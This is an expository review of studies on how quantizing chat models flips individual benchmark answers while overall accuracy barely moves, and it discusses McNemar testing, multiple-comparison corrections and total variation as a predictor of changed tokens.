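Dutta and colleagues compressed five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with six quantization methods and compared their answers with those of the 16-bit originals. Accuracy mostly stayed within a point or two, but many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they call flips. The 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B chat made with the bitsandbytes library has exactly the same WinoGrande accuracy as the original, but 74 of its answers (5.84%) flipped, 37 in each direction.

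The changes balanced, even though the original 70B model had 949 right answers on WinoGrande and only 318 wrong ones, because 11.6% of the wrong answers flipped and only 3.9% of the right ones did. Models are less confident in their wrong answers. On MMLU and three other tests, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices was smaller when the first choice was wrong, and answers with a small gap flipped more often. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a similar finding by Proskurina and colleagues, that most of the damage from quantization occurs on items where the original model already had low confidence.

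Gains and losses on individual items often nearly cancel out. Across 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found that the median share of changed items was about five times the median change in accuracy.

Readers can run McNemar's test on a table that gives both the accuracy change and the flip rate, because the flips are the discordant items and the change is the difference between answers gained and answers lost. Dutta and colleagues' WinoGrande table has 28 such comparisons. Five are significant at the 5% level, when about 1.4 would be expected by chance. Four of the five are losses, the clearest of them for Yi-6B chat with the 4-bit GPTQ method (73 answers lost, 45 gained, p = 0.01). The fifth is a gain of 22 items for the same model with another 4-bit method, AWQ, and is probably luck. None of the five remains significant after a Bonferroni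 or Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Some 4-bit copies are probably slightly worse on WinoGrande, but readers can't tell which ones from this table.

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even if accuracy holds, because users expect a compressed model to behave like the original. As evidence of harm, they report GPT-4's grades for the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation questions. After compression to 4 bits, the 70B model's score fell from 7.50 to 7.32 out of 10 on the first part and from 7.35 to 6.71 on the second. But the 13B model's scores rose with the same method, from 7.02 to 7.36 on the first part and from 6.00 to 6.25 on the second. With 80 questions and one judge, differences of this size are weak evidence either way.

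Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, object that answers also flip without compression. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total and compared each altered version with the original run. They pooled all the items and calculated p-values with a one-sided exact McNemar test, which tests only for losses.

| Change | Flips | Loss (points) | p-value |
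|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Different graphics processor | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit version (FP8) | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored context | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 | under 0.00001 |

The flips in the first two rows come from rounding differences, which can change the answer when two options score almost equally. The third and fourth rows have almost the same flip rate, but only the fourth shows a loss of accuracy, so a high flip rate does not prove damage. The fourth row's loss of 0.79 points is unmistakable on a test this long, which undermines Dutta and colleagues' description of differences up to two points as negligible.

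A loss may affect only one benchmark, so Kübler and colleagues add two other ways of combining the results. One tests whether the largest standardised drop on any benchmark is larger than chance would produce, and the other, Fisher's method, combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks. They report a loss if any of the three tests is significant, which can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. For example, a version with 8-bit weights had an overall loss of 0.11 points with a p-value of 0.21, but the rule still flags it because both of the additional tests gave p-values of about 0.01. Kübler and colleagues also warn that a model that passes may still have lost a little accuracy.

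Whether flips matter depends on what the compressed model is for. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives examples of uses where the goal is agreement with the original, such as a system that reuses stored outputs. Felicio measured how often the most probable next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The rate was close to the total variation between the original's and the copy's predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The median ratio was 1.05, so a developer who publishes the total variation has in effect published the rate of changed tokens. Felicio stresses that this describes the model's decisions, not their quality. For someone who only wants correct answers on WinoGrande, 37 flips in each direction cancel out, and the question is then how large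 a loss in accuracy 1,267 items can rule out.
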